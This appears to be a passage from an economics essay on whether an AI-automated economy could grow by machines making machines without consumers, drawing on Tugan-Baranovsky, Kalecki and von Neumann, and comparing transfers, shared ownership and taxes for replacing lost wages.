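After ten years households consume 40% less, output has more than doubled, and firms have sold everything. Tugan-Baranovsky went much further. In a passage that the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps them all running. If the owners don't want more consumer goods, the economy can use its coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out.

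As evidence, Tugan-Baranovsky pointed out that in every industrial country the industries making producer goods were growing faster than those making consumer goods. The German Marxist Karl Kautsky replied that this mostly reflected longer supply chains. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now helped make one shirt, including those that made the rails and engines that carried the cotton. Most of the firms in that chain make producer goods, but the chain still ends in a shirt for a consumer.

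### Why anyone would keep investing

Luxemburg accepted that the sums could work indefinitely on paper, with the coal industry expanding so that the iron industry can expand, which lets the machine industry expand, and so on. But she asked for whose sake owners were producing if they invested their profits instead of consuming them, and called using machines to build more machines forever a "merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that capitalism can grow only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants and colonies, and would stall once it had absorbed them.

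Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption. That reading is more useful here than the argument that workers are too poor to buy what they make, because the table works only if firms raise investment from 15 to 182 while their sales to households fall every year.

In a 1967 essay included in *Selected Essays* (1971), Kalecki wrote that Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg had both made serious mistakes. Tugan-Baranovsky showed that enough investment would let firms sell everything they produced, but then assumed that they would invest that much. Luxemburg wrote as if capitalists decided together whether to invest. Kalecki remarked that if they did, they might invest just as Tugan-Baranovsky described, but they "certainly do not invest as a class". Each firm invests when it expects to sell more.

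Kalecki's example shows how fragile this makes growth. Suppose firms have capital of 300, produce 100 a year and invest 21, or 7% of their capital. Wear uses up 3%, so capital and output grow by 4% a year. Every firm finds buyers for the extra output, so every firm keeps investing. If owners become slightly more cautious and invest 6%, or 18, output falls from 100 to about 86, on Kalecki's assumption that consumption keeps its usual proportion to investment. A seventh of the equipment then stands idle, which gives firms a reason to invest even less. The economy has no tendency to return to 4% growth, and it could settle at zero growth.

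Kalecki thought new technology could keep growth going without outside buyers, because a firm that invests today expects an advantage over those that invested yesterday. This is the essay's best support for Mao's idea that AI could keep finding profitable things to build. But innovation may produce some growth while leaving much of the equipment idle.

Kalecki also corrected Luxemburg's account of outside buyers. Only exports in excess of imports add to demand, and somebody has to lend foreigners the money to buy them. Government purchases don't help if the state pays for them by taxing workers, who then buy less. By the 1960s Kalecki thought American arms spending was the main source of this outside demand. He found it even more absurd for people's jobs to depend on making weapons than for an economy to run on machines making machines, as Tugan-Baranovsky had imagined.

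*Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) adds consumers who buy on credit to the list of outside buyers and draws a stronger conclusion from Kalecki's essay. Firms build capacity for the sales they expect, so in the long run the economy grows about as fast as the spending that doesn't itself add capacity, such as government purchases, exports and consumer purchases on credit. If that is right, firms can't drive growth for long by investing to supply each other.

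### Two companies and no customers

Scott Alexander imagined the smallest possible version of Tugan-Baranovsky's economy in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy*. One company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel and half a year to build, then produces 12 tonnes over the next half year before it wears out. Steel sells for $100 a tonne and a robot for $1,100.

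| For each robot | Robot maker | Steel company |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $1,000 for 10 tonnes of steel | $1,100 for the robot |
| Receives | $1,100 for the robot | $1,200 for 12 tonnes of steel |
| **Profit** | **$100** | **$100** |

Both companies make money, and neither has a human customer. If they start with 1,000 tonnes of steel, they build 100 robots, which produce 1,200 tonnes by the next year. That is enough for 120 robots, and output keeps growing 20% a year.

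Unlike the consultancy and the software company, which sold to each other for ever without making a profit as a group, the two companies here make a combined profit because the robots leave behind more steel than they use up. That profit is $20,000 in the first year, which is exactly what the extra 200 tonnes are worth. Kalecki's rule about profits still holds, because nobody consumes anything and the whole profit consists of investment.

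So the owners can keep the loop growing at 20% only if they always reinvest all the profit. The robot maker has $110,000 from selling its first 100 robots, but the next year's steel costs $120,000. The missing $10,000 is the steel company's profit, so the steel company has to lend it to the robot maker or use it to buy the robot maker's shares, much as Nvidia planned to finance OpenAI.

The physical conditions matter more than the financial ones. If a robot produced only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink by 10% a year whatever the prices were. At 20% annual growth, 100 robots would become 8.3 billion after a century and contain 83 billion tonnes of steel, more than forty times annual world production. Ore, energy or land would eventually run short. Trammell thinks this is probably a long way off, since owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of global income and that share shows few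 signs of rising.

### Von Neumann's model

A real economy has millions of products, so a working example with two products proves little. The mathematician John von Neumann solved the general case in a paper he presented at Princeton in 1932, which appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945).

The model contains any number of goods and any number of processes, each of which uses up some goods and turns out others after one period. A machine that has been running for a year counts as a different good from a new one, which is how von Neumann handles wear. He then looks for a state in which everything grows at the same rate, subject to two conditions:

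- The economy can't use more of any good than it made in the previous period. If it makes more than it needs, the price of that good is zero.
- No process earns more than the going rate of interest, because competition would remove the extra profit. Firms don't run a process that earns less.

Von Neumann proved that such a state always exists and has a single growth rate, which equals the interest rate and is the fastest the technology allows. In the robot loop, competition would push the robot's price down slightly, to about $1,095. Both companies would then earn 9.5% every half-year, or 20% a year, the same as their growth rate.

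An economy whose goods exist only to make other goods is therefore logically consistent, however many industries it has. The proof shows only what could happen if everyone kept investing, and doesn't explain why they would, which was Kalecki's problem.

Von Neumann included workers in his model, but he assumed that the supply of labour could expand without limit, that workers receive only the necessities of life, and that owners reinvest everything else. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that this removes any distinction between producers and consumers, so a household is one more process, which turns food into work.

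Suppose each robot needs a mechanic, and producing the mechanic's food wears out tools containing 1 tonne of steel. Each robot then takes 11 tonnes of steel in all, and growth drops from 20% to about 9%. If mechanics ate twice as well, using up 2 tonnes, growth would stop. Better living standards in this economy only use up steel that could have gone into more robots, as higher fuel consumption would.

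The assumption of unlimited labour is false for human workers. If each robot needs its own mechanic and there are only 1,000 mechanics, the 1,001st robot is useless. AI could make the assumption true, because the economy could produce robots that repair other robots. Trammell argues that rich economies haven't reached this point. If machines could already multiply without people, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth has been roughly steady for centuries.

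Trammell gave a more direct measure in the conversation with Patel. He traced the price of American computers and electronics back through all the suppliers and found that about half of it goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers along the chain. The capital share has been very stable. Even in the electronics industry, it is only about half of the 100% it would be in the robot loop.

### Building more than anyone can use

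Owners who reinvest may be waiting to consume more later. In *The Golden Rule of Accumulation* (1961), Edmund Phelps worked out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Keeping an extra $100 of machinery in step with the economy then costs $8 a year. If that machinery adds only $6 to output, people consume $2 less every year than they would have without it, and they never get anything in return. Phelps's *golden rule* is to stop adding machinery when the extra output just covers the cost. An economy that goes past this point has *over-accumulated* capital.

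In *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989), Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser tested whether economies had accumulated too much capital by comparing what owners receive from all their capital with what they invest. An economy passes if owners regularly receive more than they invest. The United States had passed every year since 1929, and so had the six other rich countries in the study. François Geerolf repeated the test with better data in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency* and found that no rich country clearly passes, and that Japan and South Korea fail.

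In the economy of 100 with a labour share of 5%, owners receive 95 and firms invest 53.5 to keep output up. That leaves owners 41.5 to take out, so even this extreme case passes. In the robot loop, the companies invest exactly what they earn, so the loop is on the borderline. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* gives the general rule that growth equals the interest rate multiplied by the fraction of profits that owners save. If the owners in the loop spent half their profits, by selling 100 of the 200 extra tonnes to a yacht maker, growth would drop from 20% to 10%.

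Whether an economy of machines making machines over-accumulates depends on whether returns fall as machines are added. In Phelps's example, extra machinery earns little because the people who use the machines already have plenty. In the loop, 10 tonnes always become 12, however many robots there are. Waiting another year always yields more, so the owners never reach a point where they have clearly built too much, even though they never consume. Most growth models rule this out by assuming that nobody plans to hold wealth for ever without using it.

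### Owners who want to own more

Some people might expand production for its own sake. Luxemburg thought it absurd to think capitalists were "fanatical supporters" of doing so. Trammell and Patel think a few such people would be enough to sustain an economy of machines making machines.

The heaviest savers could come to own most of the wealth within a century. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and full automation keeps that return from falling as people save more. Most owners spend half of what they earn, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. A small group spends only a tenth, so its wealth grows by 18%. If that group starts with 1% of all wealth, it has 25% after fifty years and 92% after a hundred. By then the economy invests about 87% of what it earns.

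Trammell adds that owners would have to take the right amount of risk and keep their heirs from spending the money. Historically, owners have been bad at preserving fortunes after their deaths, leaving them to children who squandered them or to foundations that gave them away. But rich people may live much longer in the future, and AI might run a trust according to its founder's wishes for centuries.

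Imas isn't convinced that many people want wealth for its own sake. Past industrialists wanted admiration, and bought things and built libraries to get it. When Trammell and Patel replied that a handful of exceptions could be enough if wealth became concentrated, Imas had no answer. Patel's example is Elon Musk, who talks about putting mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers) on the moon and probably doesn't care whether people or machines build them.

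People can also accumulate wealth for other ends. Those who want to spread a religion or a political system may be in an arms race with rivals saving for the opposite cause. Some utilitarians would want enough wealth to create vast numbers of happy beings. If AI systems rather than people ran firms, or if they owned themselves, the ones that reinvested most would come to own most, whatever their original purpose. It would then be unclear whether a machine building a copy of itself should count as investment or consumption.

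Alexander thinks such owners would influence spending only in proportion to their money. A philanthropist could leave a fortune to an automated charity that funds mathematics forever, but if it held 0.1% of the wealth, the other 99.9% of spending would still follow what people wanted. Trammell and Patel calculate how that 0.1% could grow.

### Whether it would collapse like a bubble

A common objection is that production with no end user is a bubble that will burst. In Bukharin's version, coal and iron either go into making things people use, which somebody has to buy, or serve only to make more coal and iron. In the second case, he wrote, the one remaining worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling.

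Shares in the robot loop resemble a bubble, because they never pay a dividend and are worth something only if another buyer wants them. Jean Tirole's *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (1985) shows when such a bubble can last. Its value has to grow as fast as the interest rate, or investors would hold something else. If the economy grows more slowly than that, the bubble eventually becomes too big for anyone to buy, and since investors can see this coming, it never starts. If the economy grows at least as fast, the bubble can last indefinitely. In von Neumann's model the growth rate equals the interest rate, so this condition alone doesn't force a collapse.

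The loop could end if the owners changed their minds. Suppose that after fifty years it has 910,000 robots and the owners decide they would like houses. If the robots can build houses, the owners have lost little by waiting, but if the robots can only mine, the owners have a large stock of steel, most of it worthless. Owners of a data centre that can run any kind of software are in a much better position than owners of a mine, and the more general AI is, the less its owners stand to lose. However, even a small change of mind could cause the kind of collapse Kalecki described, because each company's sales depend on the others continuing to invest. Owners who want wealth for its own sake would be less likely to change their minds.

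Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately finance a closed loop. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and a company that serves nobody has no obvious reason to exist. But a loop could form by accident if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from a shopper. If each firm slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine could end up doing something no shopper wants. Alexander mentions a proposal to spend millions on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could react slightly faster, and wonders whose needs that would meet. However, people still own the shares at the end of every chain, and they can notice when they aren't getting anything.

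A complete loop therefore seems possible but unlikely to arise from ordinary investors, who invest so that they can spend later. A partial loop, in which machine-making grows much faster than consumption for several decades, has much weaker requirements, and a few very rich people who prefer building to spending might produce it.

### What most people could buy

In the ten-year example at the start, output more than doubled while consumption fell by 40%, so GDP would have shown a boom. Even if firms can do without consumers and avoid a slump, most people may be able to buy very little.

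Fast growth could soften the loss to workers. If their share of income fell to 5%, the economy would have to grow twelvefold to bring their income back to where it started, which would take about fourteen years at 20% a year and about a century at 2.4%. Trammell also points out that high returns would let small savings produce substantial income. At a 20% return, the median American shareholding would bring in about $10,400 a year, roughly ten times its dividends today, though many families own no shares. But workers' share might keep shrinking, as it does in Restrepo's model, and an investor who earns 20% on a data centre can outbid most households for the same electricity or land.

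People would lose influence as well as income. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that incentive weakens everywhere at about the same time, even if no AI system seizes power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect their citizens because they don't need a productive population to tax. A government funded by AI revenue would have the same reason to neglect its schools.

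Both arguments are about incentives, which governments don't always follow, but the arguments are strongest in the world the objection describes. Reuther's question to the car company had force because the company needed somebody to buy its cars. If companies can prosper by selling machines to each other, they no longer have that reason to care whether ordinary people have money. Mao thinks even the owners may not be safe, since shares are worth something only as long as everyone agrees to respect them. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful and think voters could keep control of the state after their work had lost its value. They also think taxing the owners would in one way be easier than it is now, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard.

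## Replacing lost wages with transfers or shared ownership

If voters keep control of the state, they can tax the owners and give the money to people who have lost their wages. Martin Ford now makes a similar argument. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for an advocacy group, reports his view that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else will have to.

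A transfer adds to total spending only if the people who receive the money spend more of it than the people who pay would have. In Imas's example economy, moving a dollar from owners to workers raises spending by 70 cents at first. That 70 cents becomes income, mostly for owners, who spend a little of it. In total, output rises by about 92 cents.

### How much would have to move

In the version without investment, output falls to 52 when the labour share drops to 5%. At an output of 100, workers and owners would spend 23.5 out of their income and baseline consumption would add 40, leaving total spending 36.5 short of output. Each dollar moved from owners to workers raises spending by 70 cents, so the government would have to move about 52 to keep output at 100.

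| Labour share | Output without transfers | Transfer that restores output to 100 | Tax on owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | 7 | 14% |
| 30% | 68 | 27 | 39% |
| 5% | 52 | 52 | 55% |

In every row, workers end up with about 57, close to the 60 they earned before AI. The calculation holds prices, baseline consumption and both groups' spending habits fixed, and assumes that taxes do not change how owners run their machines.

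The size of the transfer needed is sensitive to those spending habits. If people spent only 70 cents of each dollar of transfers, the government would have to move 73 instead of 52. If owners spent 40 cents of each dollar instead of 20, 35 would be enough. If owners spent 58 cents, transfers would not be needed to maintain output, though workers would still need help.

### The payments of 2020 and 2021

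During the pandemic, the US government sent most adults three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, totaling about $814 billion. It borrowed the money, so nobody had to cut spending at the time to pay for it.

Americans spent less than half of the first 2020 stimulus payment straight away. In a survey by Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber (2020), they said they had spent or would spend about 40% of it, and would save the rest or use it to pay off debts. Using bank records, Scott Baker and colleagues found in *Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments* that people spent 25 to 40 cents of each dollar in the first weeks. Those with little in the bank spent the most.

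Enlarged unemployment benefits are a closer precedent for replacing lost wages. From April to July 2020 the government added $600 a week to the usual benefit. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that this gave about three quarters of eligible workers more than their old pay. Spending normally falls after a job loss, but recipients' spending rose by about 10%. It fell by 14% within a month of the supplement expiring. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong and colleagues concluded that the extra money raised spending a lot and slowed people's return to work only a little.

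In the summer of 2021, about half the states ended the extra unemployment benefits early. Kyle Coombs and colleagues followed people who were on benefits that spring. In states that withdrew early, these people on average lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 more from work, and spent $145 less.

These programmes also contributed to inflation. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the US with other rich countries and estimated in 2022 that US income support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages. Both explanations can be right, because extra spending raises prices when goods are in short supply. In Imas's slump, firms could meet the extra demand by running idle machines. The US in late 2026 has much less slack,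 with low unemployment and high inflation, so large new payments funded by borrowing would probably raise prices.

### Payments that last

Wages lost to AI might never come back, so evidence from long-running programmes is more useful than evidence from short ones. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000, from a state fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though more people worked part-time. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that residents' extra spending created jobs at local businesses.

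Lorenz Kueng (2018) found that Alaskan households spent about 25% of the dividend on everyday goods and services within three months. High-income households spent more than half, which doesn't fit the idea that the rich spend less of each extra dollar. Kueng argues that a $1,000 payment is so small for a rich household that it loses little by not planning ahead. This reasoning probably wouldn't apply to the far larger profits in Imas's example.

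OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran the best recent US trial of cash transfers. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They estimated in a companion paper that recipients spent roughly 65 to 80 cents of each dollar, after adjusting for spending people forgot to report.

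A trial that gives cash to 1,000 people scattered over two states can't show how transfers affect local shops, because the recipients are too few to noticeably change any shop's sales. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied a more concentrated programme in Kenya, where a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022) estimated that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, while prices rose by only about 0.1%, so local firms apparently had room to sell more. However, the money came from abroad, so nobody nearby had to pay for the transfers.

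### Four ways to replace pay

A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for the roughly 270 million adults in the US would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of GDP, although many of them would pay part of it back in tax.

A *negative income tax* pays the most to people who earn nothing and reduces the payment as earnings rise. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 would receive a $7,000 payment, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. This costs much less than a basic income while most people have jobs. If wages collapsed, nearly everyone would qualify and the two would cost about the same.

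*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference between a worker's old pay and the pay in a new, worse job. A federal programme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that the programme got people back to work sooner and paid for itself. But wage insurance can't help workers who don't find a new job or graduates who were never hired. Young people shut out of entry-level jobs seem to be the group AI has hurt most so far.

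*Universal basic capital* gives everyone shares, or a stake in a fund that owns shares, and people live partly on the dividends.

| | How soon it pays | Who gets it | Cost in the US | How easily a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | weeks | every adult | $3.2 trillion a year | by changing the budget |
| Negative income tax | weeks, if income records are current | people with low earnings | lower, but rises as wages fall | by changing the budget |
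| Wage insurance for half of lost pay | once a worker finds a new job | people in worse jobs | $125 billion a year | by letting it lapse, as happened to the trade programme in 2022 |
| Capital that yields $1,000 a month | years | every adult | $65 trillion of shares | harder, if people own the shares themselves |

The wage insurance figure assumes that 14.7 million people, the top of Briggs's range, all find new jobs at 25% less than the average wage. The capital figure assumes that the shares pay out 5% a year. At that rate, the stock needed would be worth about as much as all the companies listed in the US in late 2025.

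*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies on similar grounds, and also on how much say each gives people over their lives. Imas told Patel that governments would probably need several of them, because a negative income tax sets an income floor as soon as it becomes law, while shares wouldn't help anyone who loses a job within six months.

Governments may also be slow to act. Shearing is right that they acted quickly in the pandemic, but Imas thinks they did so because it was an obvious emergency, and that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be one too. A gradual shift of people into worse jobs, as happened to the telephone operators, might not seem like an emergency. Patel worries about cases where AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. If a firm replaces a $100,000 worker with a system that costs $95,000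 to run, it saves only $5,000, far too little to compensate the worker. Trammell thinks there is only a narrow range of cases in which AI can replace many workers without making society much richer.

### Stakes that nobody can sell

Imas considers shared ownership the most promising answer. A national fund would own shares on everyone's behalf and pay dividends, which people spend much more readily than gains in share prices. The payments would keep up demand without a tax on profits that might discourage investment.

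Imas would not let people sell their stakes, because some would sell after an emergency, a bad decision or a scam and then have neither wages nor capital. Something similar happened in Russia, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs for very little to buyers who went on to control the companies. Imas concedes that the rule is paternalistic. It would also be hard on people who lost their jobs in the early years, when dividends were small and they needed cash for rent. Letting them sell part of their stake might help, but would bring back some of the risk.

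Imas also argues that owning shares protects people better than receiving a cheque, because someone who lives on a government payment depends on whoever holds power. Alaska's state-owned fund shows that the protection depends on who holds the shares. The state's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. In 2025 residents got $1,000 each, although the fund held more than $100,000 per resident. It would be harder for a government to take money from personal accounts, but it could still tax them.

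Someone also has to choose which shares a fund would own. Patel asks what would happen if the AI company Anthropic became worthless and an obscure robotics firm took its place. Imas thinks the answer depends on whether AI turns out like electricity or like social media. Electricity made money for the firms that used it, so a fund that owned part of every company would have shared in the gains. The gains from social media went mostly to the platforms, so a fund without shares in the right ones would have missed them. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best, AI looks more like electricity.

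Trammell would have governments set up a fund that buys shares across the whole stock market. This would leave out private companies, but they make up less than 20% of the combined value of US firms, excluding the smallest, and Trammell expects the big AI labs to list their shares before long. (Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed to do so.) Trammell also wants governments to decide how to raise money separately from how to distribute it. They could pay for the fund with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, instead of seizing shares in the best-known companies. A fund that bought only American shares would still miss some gains, and a poorer country would have to buy foreign shares.

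### When there are few wages to tax

All of this needs revenue, and rich countries raise much of theirs from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the most that a tax on pay can raise. If the tax is too high, people work less, so revenue peaks at some rate below 100%. As a fraction of output, the peak is

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

where ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. With an ε of 0.5, the peak is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 5% when it is 5%. The US raises about 25% of GDP from all its taxes. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on pay could raise that much.

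Economic growth from AI would help fund transfers, but perhaps not enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (reported in Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this claim with a model of the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the model, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but at unchanged tax rates the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output if health care and education keep up with demand. If governments hold those services fixed, the deficit shrinks by about 1.5% of output. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

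Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to taxes on consumption. A steady tax on what people buy falls on all wealth as its owners spend it, and it doesn't discourage saving, which is a drawback in a slump caused by too much saving. Suppose the government taxes everyone's purchases and gives the proceeds to workers, while owners still spend 20 cents of each dollar, tax included. Each dollar of tax then comes out of money that somebody would have spent on goods, and workers spend only 90 cents of it, so demand falls slightly. Demand rises only if owners keep buying as much as before and pay the tax out of their savings. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves this out because its economy always produces as much as it can. A tax on owners' income works better when the problem is a shortage of customers. A tax on *rents*, which are profits above what investors need to make a project worthwhile, would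 be best because it wouldn't discourage investment either.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy like Tugan-Baranovsky's, in which AI systems use most resources for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would raise little because people buy only a small share of what the economy makes. The government would have to take a fraction of the AI capital each year and leave the rest to grow. In their simplest case, the best fraction to take is about 4% a year.

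Many of the taxes proposed in 2026 would fall on AI use, for example on each token (the small unit of text that AI systems process). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists objections to these taxes. AI providers define what counts as a token and could change the definition. The price per token has fallen so fast that any fixed tax would soon be far too high relative to the price. A tax on domestic providers would also favour foreign ones. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services only when households buy them, through an ordinary sales tax.

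### What governments and companies have proposed

The largest proposal with a stated size is Senator Bernie Sanders's $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* puts the threshold at $200 million in AI revenue. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone a little over $1,000.

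The dividend would total $350 billion a year, or about 1.1% of GDP. If the labour share fell by ten points, as in the Citrini scenario, workers would lose about $3.2 trillion a year, nine times as much. The bill might not add much to total spending either. Recipients who spent 65 to 80 cents of each dollar would spend an extra $230–280 billion, but shareholders would lose $7 trillion in wealth. If shareholders cut their spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $224 billion less. If they cut it by 1 cent, they would spend $70 billion less. In both cases, consumption would shift from a few rich people to everyone else.

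Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses if their value fell, but a fund that owned half the shares would bear half the losses. The bill also has a problem that Korinek and Lockwood see in any surprise tax on existing capital. Such a tax doesn't discourage investment that has already happened, but investors may expect the government to impose another.

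OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the plan also calls for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings. OpenAI describes the ideas as "early and exploratory", and Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the plan doesn't settle how to pay for the fund. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares. A fund that kept all the shares would own half of each company after about 27 years.

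Amodei has suggested that, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. In the meantime, he favours wage insurance and tax breaks for firms that keep their staff, which resemble Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidies. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz now thinks basic income deserves serious consideration, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, thinks it could cushion the disruption. None of the three has given a figure for it.

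### Whether owners would pay to keep their customers

Reich thinks the political will for redistribution depends partly on AI leaders realising how much they need a public that can afford their products. Imas agrees that companies should worry about demand. People who make this argument often cite Henry Ford, who roughly doubled pay to $5 a day in 1914, supposedly so that workers could buy his cars. The raise made more sense as a way to stop workers from quitting in enormous numbers. Ford had about 14,000 workers and sold around 200,000 cars a year, so even if every worker had bought one that year, their purchases would have made up only 7% of sales.

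Owners as a group would get most of their tax back through higher profits. In the example economy with a labour share of 5%, they pay 52 in tax, and the recovery in sales raises their profits by 45. That leaves them with 43, compared with 50 if they had let the economy shrink. Each dollar of tax therefore costs them about 13 cents, because workers save some of what they receive. Owners would break even only if workers spent the whole transfer.

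When investment is included, a transfer slightly raises owners' after-tax income. In Imas's version where firms cut investment as sales fall, the economy shrinks from 100 to 37, and a transfer of 55 restores it to 100. Owners' after-tax income rises from 35.5 to 40. But replacing worn-out machines then costs them 15 a year instead of 6, which leaves them with 25 instead of 29.5, though they own a much larger business.

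No single owner has a reason to replace lost wages voluntarily, because the extra sales are spread across all firms. For the same reason, a basic income doesn't change how much each firm automates. Owners could back a tax that applied to all of them, but some would gain more than others. A supermarket chain that earned little from AI would pay a small part of the tax and receive a lot of the new spending. A chip maker would pay far more and receive little of that spending directly, because its customers are other companies.

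If firms can sell to each other, the owners' motive to fund transfers mostly disappears. Suppose firms invest the 53.5 that keeps output at 100 without relying on workers' spending. Sales haven't fallen, so a transfer can't raise them. It only moves goods from owners to workers, and each dollar transferred costs the owners a full dollar instead of 13 cents.
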